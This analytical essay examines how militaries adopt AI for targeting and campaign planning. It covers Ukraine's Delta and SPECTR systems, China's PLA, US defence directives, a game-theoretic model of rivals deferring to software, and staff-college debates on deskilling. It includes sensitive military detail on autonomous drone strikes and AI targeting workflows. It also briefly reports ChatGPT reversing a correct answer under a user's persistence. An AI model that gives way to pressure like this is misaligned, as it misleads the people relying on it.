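Armies may lose access to a language model even without another war. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models within six months, CSIS reports. Anthropic went to court, and other companies agreed to supply models for secret networks. If American headquarters spent some weeks without a language model before a replacement arrived, their records could show whether planning became slower or worse. Foreign armies would probably never see those records, so they would still have to guess how the loss affected planning.

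## Ukraine: AI adopted from below under fire

Ukraine has had more reason than any other country to hand military work to software. Russia invaded in February 2022 with far more soldiers, guns and money, and defeat could have ended Ukraine's independence. Ukrainian forces now run much of the war with software first developed by volunteers, engineers and junior officers. Yet Ukraine's generals still seem to plan their own campaigns, which suggests that the threat of defeat may not be enough to overcome officers' resistance to machines.

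### Soldiers who asked for maps

When fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the army was short of almost everything. Russian artillery could hit a position within fifteen minutes of finding it and caused 80 percent of Ukrainian losses at the time, according to Cooper in *….and now something entirely different…*. Soldiers told Army SOS, a volunteer group delivering gear to the front, that their only maps were Soviet ones from the 1980s. One said there was now a village where there used to be a field, Global Village Space reports. Army SOS asked programmers in Kyiv to put satellite images on tablets instead of printing maps, and then kept adding what soldiers asked for. The result was Kropyva ("nettle"), which lets an observer mark an enemy position, sends the position to nearby guns and calculates how to aim them.

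Accounts usually credit GIS Arta, which came out of the same war, to Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer who had already written a firing calculator for howitzer crews. An observer enters a target, and the software matches it with a suitable gun in range, which explains the nickname in the title of New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023).

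Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew drones to find targets for the artillery. Co-founder Yaroslav Honchar recalls in Dnes.bg's *Украйна има ново оръжие* that they had to relay each sighting through a chain of radio calls, and the target was often gone by the time anyone could fire. NATO helped pay for a shared digital map. In 2016 some of the volunteers joined the army and built the first version of Delta in unit A2724, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*.

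Kahn and colleagues list all three programs as AI decision-support systems, but that label overstates what the early versions did. Kropyva started as maps and a ballistic calculator, and Delta as a map. So the tools Ukrainians first adopted from below were mostly digital maps. The AI came later, much of it from the defence ministry.

### From donated tablets to a minister's order

Kropyva spread without any general's approval, because volunteers raised money for tablets and gave them to units that asked for them. By 2025 it had hundreds of thousands of users, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which summarised a report by the security expert Kateryna Aniskina.

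Delta had a harder time. The army largely resisted it for years and kept its paper maps and radios, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, a Vietnamese account that closely follows the New York Times report *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). Unit A2724 closed, and in 2021 the ministry opened a technology centre that continued its work. It isn't clear whether the unit closed because somebody disliked Delta or as part of an ordinary reorganisation.

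As Russian columns drove towards Kyiv in 2022, the army asked Honchar to help find their weak points. He used Delta to combine intelligence with reports from civilians who had seen tanks pass their homes, and within days Ukrainian forces attacked where the columns were vulnerable. Delta's role may have been exaggerated, since The Japan Times (2022) reported that military headquarters had deployed the system only that August, when it "had barely been tested in battle".

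The ministry's centre took Delta over from Aerorozvidka in 2023, and the whole defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024 (CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*). The decision came from the headquarters of the president, the supreme commander-in-chief (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units*). A year later the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered its use at every level as the only source for exchanging data (Censor.NET's *DELTA system to be implemented at all levels of Defense Forces*). After about eight years, adoption from below still needed an order from above to complete it.

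### Points for a tank, points for a soldier

Drone crews have their own reasons to use the ministry's software. They enter each flight in Mission Control, part of Delta, and the results go automatically into a ranking that awards points for verified kills, according to Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026). The top-ranked units get priority for new equipment. Vernon's *Fighting for Survival* describes brigades spending their points in an online marketplace, where they order drones directly from manufacturers. Kill claims need video evidence, so they are harder to invent than the body counts in Vietnam.

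Whoever sets the point values can redirect drone crews without giving them an order. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, and the authorities raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12. In an hour, a crew might have a 10 percent chance of destroying a tank on one road or a 50 percent chance of killing a soldier on another. The first road would yield an average of 4 points an hour. The second would have yielded 3 before the change and 6 after it, so a crew that wanted points would switch to the second road.

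Deciding how much a tank matters compared with a soldier is judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and field commanders used to make most of these decisions. A brigade commander can still order a crew to watch a quiet road, but the crew now loses points by obeying. Some of the commander's judgment has therefore moved to officials in Kyiv, but none has moved to AI.

In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky also ordered the creation of a separate service for drone specialists, the Unmanned Systems Forces. In June 2025 he gave command of it to Robert Brovdi, a grain trader before the invasion who had volunteered and built one of the most successful drone units. The service offers the kind of promotion path that Stephen Rosen thought lasting reform needs, and that path opened much faster than the one for American drone pilots. It also lets officers take pride in fighting with machines.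 But the General Staff kept responsibility for campaigns, while the new service plans drone operations.

### What the software does now

Ukrainian forces rely most heavily on AI in the last stretch of a drone's flight, when Russian jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot picks a target, and the drone can lock on and finish the attack without a stable connection, according to РБК-Україна's *У Міноборони створять ШІ, що прогнозуватиме дії ворога*. In April 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister since January, said that some drones could strike by themselves after detecting a target, and that turrets and ground robots could identify targets and hold positions (24 Канал's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте*). He did not say how common these systems were.

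AI also searches video. Vezha, a program that began in a Territorial Defence battalion, helps troops analyse footage from hundreds of drones. The ministry's own system, Avengers, detected about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in 2024. At a command post that Méheut and Konovalova describe, the software put green frames around Russian equipment, blue around Ukrainian forces and orange around anything it could not classify. A red frame marked a running Russian soldier. A duty officer entered the soldier's position, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes.

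Ukraine's use of AI for forecasting and planning is newer. According to 24 Канал's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів*, in October 2026 Ukraine had a model ready to predict Russian drone attacks and was still testing another to plan artillery operations, both developed with NATO. Several combat units are testing SPECTR, a ministry system that Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, calls "an operating system for waging war" in UNN's *It will predict the enemy's actions*. SPECTR is meant to recommend courses of action and predict the enemy's next moves.

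On the ladder from sorting information to being followed by default, these uses sit roughly as follows:

| Work | Rung | Who did it before |
|---|---|---|
| Marking vehicles and soldiers in video | First: sorts information | Drone crews and analysts |
| Predicting drone attacks | Second: forecasts | Intelligence staff |
| Matching a gun to a target | Fourth: recommends one option | Artillery officers |
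| Steering a drone to a chosen target | Fifth: followed by default, for the end of the flight | Drone pilots |
| Drafting courses of action (SPECTR) | Third or fourth, in trials | Headquarters staff |

Ukrainian forces rely on AI most for the smallest decisions. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post draws a similar line between the front, where software makes urgent local decisions within limits that a commander sets, and headquarters, where the commander "remains the sole decision-maker". Its description of the front fits Ukraine well, but it offers no evidence of what happens inside headquarters.

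### Soviet habits in the headquarters

Ukraine inherited a Soviet command system in which senior headquarters wrote detailed plans and subordinates reported upwards and waited for orders. It also inherited the paperwork. According to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, the forces produced nearly 20 million paper requests a year at the peak, and commanders spent up to 70 percent of their time on clerical tasks. An app replaced the forms, and few officers probably regretted losing that work. The figures come from the ministry, which wanted credit for the app.

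Other software lets the ministry see how well officers command. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister who led drone troops in 2023, says Mission Control helps to show which units are well managed. Since September 2025, soldiers requesting a transfer through the ministry's app have been able to give an incompetent commander as the reason, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The military branch behind Ukraine’s battlefield apps turns to weapons bureaucracy*. In May 2025 a battalion commander, Oleksandr Shyrshyn, had publicly asked to leave his post over what he called stupid objectives. His complaint suggests that digital maps had not ended the habit of imposing plans from above.

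The best evidence on campaign planning comes from Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief responsible for technology. In May 2026 he said that staffs at every headquarters from battalion level up were assessing the enemy and their own forces, and that "people do all of this now". He wants AI agents to do the analysis in seconds and give commanders proposals (24 Канал's *ВСУ переходят на ИИ-командование*). Lebedenko was arguing for change, so he may have exaggerated how much people still did by hand. Still, a senior general asking for planning software counts against the idea that generals will always resist it.

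Ukrainian commanders have let formal analysis change a campaign at least once. In the summer of 2022 they war-gamed a broad southern offensive with American officers, and the poor results helped persuade Kyiv to attempt something narrower. But the Americans were also supplying weapons and advising caution, so it is hard to tell whether the analysis or American influence mattered more. Two years later General Oleksandr Syrskyi sent troops into Russia's Kursk region under a plan he had shared with very few people, so he is unlikely to have put it into widely used software beforehand.

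### Did necessity do it?

The timing supports the view that necessity overcomes professional resistance. Ukraine had been fighting in the east since 2014, yet mass adoption of Delta began only with the full invasion, according to РБК-Украина's *Секрет украинских побед*. Gunners adopted Kropyva in the earlier war, when they were already under Russian shelling, and headquarters adopted Delta once Russian tanks were approaching Kyiv. Both groups changed their methods when the danger reached them. "This is the only chance to win for us," Myronenko says of Ukraine's reliance on technology and markets.

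But other things also changed in 2022. Starlink terminals gave front-line troops a reliable connection to the foreign servers where Delta stores its data. The developers released more than 30 updates that year, so officers accepted a better version than the one they had refused. Many of the people using and promoting Delta were also new to the military. Artem Romaniukov, who works in the ministry's digital directorate, ran a start-up until he enlisted in February 2022. People like him had not built careers on paper maps, so some of the shift came from newcomers replacing the resisters rather than from resisters changing their minds.

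Russia is a rough comparison, because its army shares Ukraine's Soviet inheritance but has not faced national defeat. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted by Fortune (2026), says senior Russian commanders have resisted change. But by December 2024 a Russian artillery academy was teaching cadets to use a system much like Kropyva (Militarnyi's *Russian Army Implements Glaz/Groza Command and Control System*). Gunners apparently want better gunnery even when their country's survival is not at stake.

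The most serious objection to the argument from necessity is that Ukrainians mostly delegated perception and aiming. Commanders say Delta cut the time between detection and strike from about 20 minutes to between three and five. In 2024 troops were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to it each month, or about 14 a minute, far more than a staff could follow on paper. Officers do not rise to general by spotting tanks in video, and a general who receives the results has more to command than before. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that danger makes officers accept machines for work they do not much value, but little evidence of whether they would give up the work that earned them their rank.

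Planning software is the better test, and the push for it came as the danger was easing. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, according to CFR, and the ministry opened its AI centre the next month. Tsvok justifies the work mainly by competition. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports his argument that the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" will gain the advantage. If the fighting continues, he expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years (ForUA, *Штучний інтелект сформує нову модель ведення війни*, 2026). Fear of defeat surely mattered too, since Ukraine was still fighting a larger enemy, but Tsvok's argument would also appeal to an army at peace.

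### How far adoption from below can climb

Kropyva bypassed the generals, but it has not reached the operational level, where they plan campaigns, apparently for technical reasons. Its makers designed it for gunners, and it does not pass data between neighbouring battalions. At higher levels, Aniskina's report found a "gentle Deltanization", a shift towards Delta that the ministry's order then tried to complete. Even after the order, Janes thought it unclear whether Delta would become the main command system.

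Campaign-planning software could hardly spread the way Kropyva did. A battery can try a firing app on one gun and see the same day whether the shells land closer. A campaign plan takes months to test, depends on secret information about reserves and ammunition, and binds every unit in it. The government let nearly 700 military units buy their own equipment, but units could not choose their own campaigns. That may be why the ministry, rather than a group of volunteers, is building SPECTR.

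Software could still enter campaign planning through overworked junior staff who pass on its drafts. The general would receive a staff paper as usual and might never learn how much of it SPECTR had written. Professional pride would not prevent this, because nobody would have asked the general to give anything up.

The ministry's measurements could also influence what commanders try to achieve. In January 2026 Fedorov said his goal was to raise Russian losses to an unbearable level (UNN's *Fedorov promises radical reform of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*), and the points system counts losses better than it counts anything else. An outnumbered army on the defensive might have chosen attrition without the points system, so the system may not have shaped the strategy. It could still make other strategies harder to argue for, because a manoeuvre that disrupts the enemy's plans may produce few verified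 kills.

Fedorov also said anyone without measurable results could not stay in the system, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Przebudowa ukraińskiego wojska* (2026). If officials counted agreement with SPECTR as such a result, ambitious commanders would face the kind of career pressure Bacevich described. Nobody has reported such a plan. Yevhen Khmara has since replaced Fedorov as minister (UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*).

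## Whether rival armies and political leaders share the reluctance

Officers' reluctance to cede strategic judgment to machines slows the competition between rival militaries only if officers on both sides are reluctant and political leaders don't overrule them. If American generals insist on planning their own campaigns while Chinese generals let software do it, a president may decide that this insistence puts the United States at an unacceptable disadvantage.

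### Commanders who could not judge the situation

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party, which has bluntly criticized some of their commanders. In October 2015 the forces' official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, described "five incapables", meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide on an operation, deploy troops or deal with surprises. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko, 2019) reports that the phrase had appeared in 163 *PLA Daily* articles by the end of 2018. The Chinese sentence Blasko quotes specifies that these commanders fail when they are away from their staffs, but his translation omits this condition. The Party was therefore complaining that some officers let other people think for them, a habit that planning software could make worse.

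An officer corps whose leaders publish such criticism of it is in a weak position to claim that nobody else can judge. But the "five incapables" slogan does not prove that Chinese generals are incompetent. Blasko, a retired US Army officer, thinks the PLA criticises itself in order to improve, and he notes that some units reported problems mainly to please their superiors. The PLA's remedy was also training rather than machines, and in the summer of 2018 all four services held sessions on the five incapables for senior officers. The PLA still admits that it has not fully solved the problem, but Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, warns against dismissing ten years of progress.

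### Software for officers the Party distrusts

Chinese officers began to debate AI in command after the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at Go in 2016. Kania finds that they were more pragmatic than Americans, looking for whatever would help them win and less inclined to treat human control as an absolute requirement. She connects this pragmatism with a highly scientific view of war, which would remove one American reason for resisting, the belief that command is an art. Even so, Chinese military writers mostly expect people and machines to decide together, as *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) also found.

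The best evidence of what the PLA wants to buy is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The requests it examines cover tasks such as finding submarines, fusing sensor data and recognising faces. Some sought help with allocating resources and setting military objectives, and at least one was for software to help operational-level commanders plan responses to major events. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably trials. The requests don't show whether the products worked or whether any general used them.

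Probasco and colleagues state in their summary that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weak officers, but in their conclusions they write only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. The cautious version fits the evidence better, since buyers of software seldom put in writing that they distrust the officers who will use it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, thinks that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could turn to AI command to get around disloyal ones. But she expects such systems to be a long way off and lists poor data, unreliability and political risk among the obstacles.

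### The general in the laboratory

In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen reports that engineers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University built an "AI commander" and gave it supreme command in large computer war games. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws.

The engineers built the AI commander to stand in for senior officers in campaign simulations. Someone has to make the top decisions in these simulations, and the PLA has too few senior commanders with time to take part, according to CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which retells Chen's story. The program could still matter beyond practice games, because Nouwens expects better simulations to train officers who have never fought and to supply data for an eventual "command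 brain". For now, Chen writes, China forbids AI to lead its forces, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun".

### The Party's own brake

Party control also conflicts with machine command in everyday work. A committee of about five or six leading members makes the major decisions in a PLA unit, and the commander and the political commissar are equals, according to *Should Modern Western Militaries* (2026), published by Marine Corps University. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that this dual command may hinder fast decisions with AI. Committee members could each review a machine's plan independently, or they could approve it because no one wants to be the one to object.

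The *PLA Daily* insists that people must stay in charge. On New Year's Eve 2024 it recommended that commanders plan and AI carry out the plan under their supervision, according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). That would keep planning, the work American officers have most reason to defend, in human hands. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the newspaper by keyword for articles that gave commanders the final decision over AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the increase comes from the newspaper's growing interest in AI, but the share of articles mentioning AI that took this position also rose slightly, from about 5 to 6 percent.

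Lim also found that the newspaper defended commanders in operational language more than 20 times as often as in the language of Party control. Its usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, which an American general could also argue. Lim thinks professional officers may partly be defending their standing, but he adds that readers cannot learn from an official newspaper what individual officers believe.

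Xi Jinping, China's leader, has been removing the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia and General Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA officers with much operational experience. That left only Xi and a career discipline-inspection officer on the seven-member Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Lim infers that Xi may be counting on AI to make up for the officers he has lost. The timing is consistent with this, but Xi could have had other reasons for the purge, and China was investing in military AI long before it.

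The purge may also damage the software. Suppose a frightened division commander reports that 90 percent of his vehicles are ready when only 60 percent are. A planning program that believed him would send the division into battle with a third fewer vehicles than the plan assumed. Lim expects such false reports to harm planning tools much more than targeting tools, which rely mainly on sensors. (They would mislead a human staff too, though an old hand might know which commanders exaggerate.)

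China therefore probably has a brake on machine command, but its strongest part protects the Party's authority, which could survive without the generals' judgment. If a Party committee approved every plan the software proposed, the Party would still control the military.

### Russia's calculators

Russian military tradition may make a machine-made plan easier to accept. Soviet staff officers planned with tables of norms for how fast units moved and how many shells a task required, and calculated the "correlation of forces" between the two sides. Soviet theorists hoped to automate much of this work. But Russian doctrine holds that a single commander decides and answers for the result, a principle called *edinonachalie*. By most accounts, the designers of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership, considered making it fully automatic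 but left the last step to officers in a bunker.

These traditions are only indirect evidence of how today's Russian generals would treat a machine's campaign plan. President Vladimir Putin may matter more than any general. He prepared the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with so few people that many of his officers learned of it only days beforehand. A ruler who does not share strategic judgment with his generals might be just as unwilling to rely on software for it, or might prefer software because it has no ambitions.

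### An order from Hegseth and advice from Vance

American civilian leaders have given officers two messages about AI. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon. He told them to become an "AI-first" force. One of his seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

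Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI may not do quite what its users intend. His reasoning is close to the adoption rule, but he weighs a rival's advantage only against the machine's errors and leaves out officers' status, as one would expect of a civilian. However, he was writing about how fast to field AI and did not tell commanders to follow its advice.

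His incentives could still push them that way. Future funding for AI tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and on their effect on missions. Use is easier to count than effect, and a staff that pastes in the machine's draft uses the tool at least as much as one that questions the draft. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office, which descends from McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis, will also review the funding of exercises that do not meaningfully include AI. The exercises at risk include those in which officers would practise planning without AI.

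Hegseth also wants officers to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This would keep the software up to date, but officers who would trust a planner only after seeing its record might find that the record was for an earlier model.

Vice President JD Vance took a different view on 28 May, when he asked more than 900 new officers at the Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision-maker in warfare", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Vance to USAFA Grads*. He said they should use technology to become better but never submit to it. The officers applauded when he said that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

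Vance's appeal to professional identity was unusually direct for a politician, but it was advice in a graduation speech, while Hegseth's memorandum was an order backed by funding. Most of the graduates will not plan a campaign for at least twenty years. The two messages are compatible, since an officer can use AI for everything and still make the final decision. But the officer would need time and skill to do more than approve the AI's recommendation, and Vance's advice does not provide them.

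Senior officers have made remarks that would satisfy both Hegseth and Vance. At the same ceremony, the academy's superintendent, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, praised its rapid adoption of AI. That month, General Cogbill told an audience that AI could not replace command responsibility. Neither general was responding directly to the two politicians, and a general would be unlikely to criticise either in public. The scholars Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, were franker. They argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon's AI push changes who holds authority over decisions.

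If the two messages conflict, the fear of falling behind may well prevail. Air Force Times reported that in the week before the speech, President Trump put off signing an order for government review of AI models and told reporters he worried about losing ground to competitors such as China. That order concerned AI in general, not military planning. Civilian pressure also has limits. Robert Gates could get more drones into the air over pilots' objections, but a defense secretary cannot easily make a general trust a plan.

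### Two armies guessing about each other

In the invented example of the adoption rule, leaders deferred to their software once they put the chance that a rival had an edge above 30 percent, or above 20 percent if they didn't care about status. The rival can gain this edge only by deferring to its own software. If deferring gives it an edge half the time, a reluctant army defers when it thinks the chance that the rival has deferred is above 60 percent, and a willing army when it thinks the chance is above 40 percent.

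| Officer corps | Pressure to defer if both sides know the facts | What a false belief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both reluctant | Weak | Start a race that neither side wanted |
| One reluctant | Strong on the reluctant side, if deferring really helps | Make the reluctant side complacent, or make it copy a failure |
| Neither reluctant | Strong on both sides unless the software's errors are serious | Speed up a race that only fear of error could stop |

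In this example, both armies are reluctant to defer to machines. Each correctly thinks the other is 10 percent likely to have deferred, which puts the chance that its rival has an edge at 5 percent, so neither defers. Then the first army reads about the second's software purchases and raises its estimate to 70 percent. The chance that its rival has an edge is now 35 percent, so it defers. When the second army finds out, it puts the chance that its rival has an edge at 50 percent and defers too. By acting on a false belief, the first army has made it true. Learning of the original mistake would not help, because each army now faces a rival that has deferred.

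If only one army is reluctant to defer to machines, its rival might defer for unrelated reasons, such as distrust of its own officers. A reluctant army that knew this would put the chance that deferring gives an advantage at 50 percent and defer too. But suppose false readiness reports had corrupted the rival's software, so that deferring gave an advantage only a quarter of the time. The reluctant army should then refuse to defer even if it were certain that its rival had done so, while a government that gave no weight to officers' status would order it to defer. In this case, professional pride would keep the army from copying a rival whose software worked badly. If deferring did help, the same pride could lead to defeat in a war, especially if the army believed its rival's talk of human command and never noticed that the rival had started deferring to machines.

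If neither army is reluctant, an even chance that its rival has deferred to software is enough to make each defer too, although two reluctant armies would not. Only the software's errors can deter them. If tests showed that these errors would do harm of 60 on the same scale, instead of 20, neither army would defer even if it were sure the other had, so knowing its own software's faults would matter more to each army than knowing the enemy's plans.

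The United States and China probably come closest to having partly reluctant officers and impatient political leaders on both sides. False beliefs about the other side would then be especially dangerous, and both could easily form them. Chinese analysts can read Hegseth's order for campaign-planning agents but cannot see whether American staffs ignore them, and American analysts can count thousands of Chinese procurement requests without learning whether any general took a machine's advice. China-US Focus describes a spiral in which both sides fear falling behind and treat each other's new deployments as pressure.

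Public statements of restraint are unlikely to calm either side. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, has warned against letting algorithms determine life and death, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, but he was criticising the Americans when he said it. Beijing could dismiss Vance's speech just as easily. Ministers may also feel the fear before officers do, since hearing that China had a technology did not make Lushenko's war college students trust it more.

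Observers will probably overestimate how far a rival has deferred to machines. Governments announce AI strategies and ask companies for bids, while a staff officer who discards the machine's plan and writes a new one has good reason to keep quiet about it.

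## What staff colleges should teach about AI

A staff officer can reject a machine's plan and write a better one only if he knows how to plan without the machine. Officers learn most of their campaign planning at staff and war colleges, in their thirties and forties. Since 2025, teachers at the American colleges have been arguing over how much of that planning students should learn with AI.

### The dispute over AI in the classroom

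James Lacey, who teaches war studies at Marine Corps University, is perhaps the best-known advocate of using AI for everything. In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025), he describes letting his students use it without limits. He also decided to stop assessing their writing, because he expects AI to do most of it for the rest of their careers. Seven months later, in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), he went further and proposed that AI teach the basics for two hours on several mornings a week, leaving the rest of the day for war games, planning exercises and research.

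Lacey argues mainly from the age of war-college students, who are close to 40 or past it, have worked without AI for almost their whole careers and, in his view, know perfectly well that it makes things up. His evidence that AI sharpens their thinking is what his own students told him, and people may be poor judges of whether it does. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot made its users more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth".

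Kelly Ihme and Matt Rasmussen of the Army War College make a milder case for fluency in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2025). They want teachers to learn the tools first and then have students look for errors and biases in AI's answers. An officer who has never done this has little basis for telling good advice from bad, and will tend to accept or reject all of it. He also cannot tell a staff which parts of a plan to give to the software.

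Matthew Woessner, who has watched students use AI at the Army War College, reports in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (2025) that students who readily challenged their classmates showed "a strange type of deference" to AI. He wants a "middle way" in which students may use AI but must show at regular checkpoints that they can read, write and reason without it, much as schools teach arithmetic before handing out calculators. Such checkpoints are hard to design. One of Lacey's students used AI to predict the questions for an oral exam and draft answers, and it predicted all four questions Lacey asked.

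One of Woessner's own examples suggests that a sceptical attitude is not enough. He argued with ChatGPT about the atomic bombing of Japan until it agreed that one side's gross violations of the Geneva Convention affect the other side's obligations. Woessner thought he had corrected a mistake. But most international lawyers would support ChatGPT's first answer, that a country must protect civilians whatever its enemy does. The convention on civilians also dates from 1949, four years after the bombing. ChatGPT probably changed its answer only because he persisted. Officers need ways to check an answer other than arguing with the chatbot.

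In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, John Ringquist and David Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, make a philosophical case for scepticism. They draw on Aristotle, who held that people become brave by doing brave things, and argue that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, likewise comes only from practice in deliberating and choosing. Deferring is also a habit, so a staff that routinely lets software choose may get worse at choosing, even if the software's choices are better than its own. Ringquist and Thompson don't oppose AI, and consider it imprudent to ignore a tool that would improve a decision. They want students to practise planning both with AI and without it.

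This argument depends on what counts as practice. Kahneman and Klein argue that experience improves judgment only when the feedback is good. A student who writes a plan without AI and receives only a polite comment from an instructor gets little useful feedback. The student might learn more by testing a dozen machine-drafted plans against a live opponent, as long as the student decides what to change.

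Devine and Graham (2026), an instructor and a recent graduate of Army schools, say in *Change or Just Cheating?* that many student officers use AI for everything from essays to theses despite the rules. Some admitted to spending more time fooling AI detectors than thinking up their own arguments. They concede that hard evidence is scarce, but if they are right, a college that bans AI may produce officers who have practised neither planning for themselves nor checking a machine's work.

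### What the schools teach

Students at the US Army's staff college in Fort Leavenworth study doctrine and the planning process before they use AI to speed up planning. But instructors introduce the tools early in the year, and students are building their own by the final exercises, as two instructors explain in *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). One group used AI to map the enemy's centre of gravity (the main source of its strength) and the weak points on which it depended. This is one of the most important judgments in a campaign plan, so the students were using AI for more than clerical work. The instructors report no test of how well students could plan without AI afterwards.

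West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 school year. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* treats Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment as a sign that such teaching works. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on knowledge of AI, but the researchers did not test the same cadets before and after the teaching. Because West Point also selects its students, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of admissions.

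The first officers selected for the US Army's new AI specialty were due to move into it by 1 October 2026, according to DefenseScoop, which could not learn how many the Army wanted. AUSA's *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path* reports that they will receive graduate-level training. In June the Marine Corps chose only three people for an AI fellowship, according to its *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2026). A few specialists cannot check the plans of every headquarters, so ordinary planners will have to do most of the checking.

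Marine Corps University has moved much of its teaching into secure rooms, where students can study real capabilities and threats, and lets each of its schools run its own AI experiments. Tracy, the university's president, and Jensen write in *The Next School of War* (2026) that it is too early to judge the results. But their students tried a test that other colleges could copy, in which officers write a commander's estimate of a situation quickly and with poor information.

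Staff colleges in small countries have further difficulty teaching AI because they cannot use classified systems in class, cannot afford anything equivalent, and update their courses once a year while AI changes every month (Combes, 2025). *Educating Tomorrow's Leaders*, Combes's paper, draws on a February 2025 meeting at the Baltic Defence College in Estonia, where 13 organisations from the Baltic and Nordic region discussed AI in military education. The participants agreed that AI should find patterns and generate options while people judge what the results mean and whether they are right. Combes calls these findings empirical, but they come from discussion among practitioners, and nobody tested whether officers who work this way plan better.

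### What happens to skills that people stop using

Researchers have measured loss of skill in other work, but they have not yet measured whether AI makes officers worse at planning. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards. The margin of error for the drop runs from about 2 points to about 10. These were experienced doctors, so Lacey's point about age may reassure less than he thinks. But the study was not randomised, and busier clinics or healthier patients could explain some of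 the drop.

Students can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. Others had a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. They did 127 percent better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam.

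Flying is perhaps a closer comparison with planning. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. The sample is tiny, but planners would most need the skills that faded.

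In a Harvard physics experiment, Kestin and colleagues found that students' learning gains were roughly twice as large with an AI tutor as in class. The students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class. Lacey cites the experiment in favour of AI teaching, but he reports that students took half the time and retained twice as much in later testing. The students actually took the test straight after the lesson, so the result is weak evidence of retention. The researchers had told the tutor to go one step at a time and not give away whole solutions. Together with the Turkish result, this suggests that AI can help people learn if it leaves the thinking to them.

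### Do the two aims compete?

An officer needs both fluency and unaided skill to find the flaws in a machine's plan, but the two compete for time.

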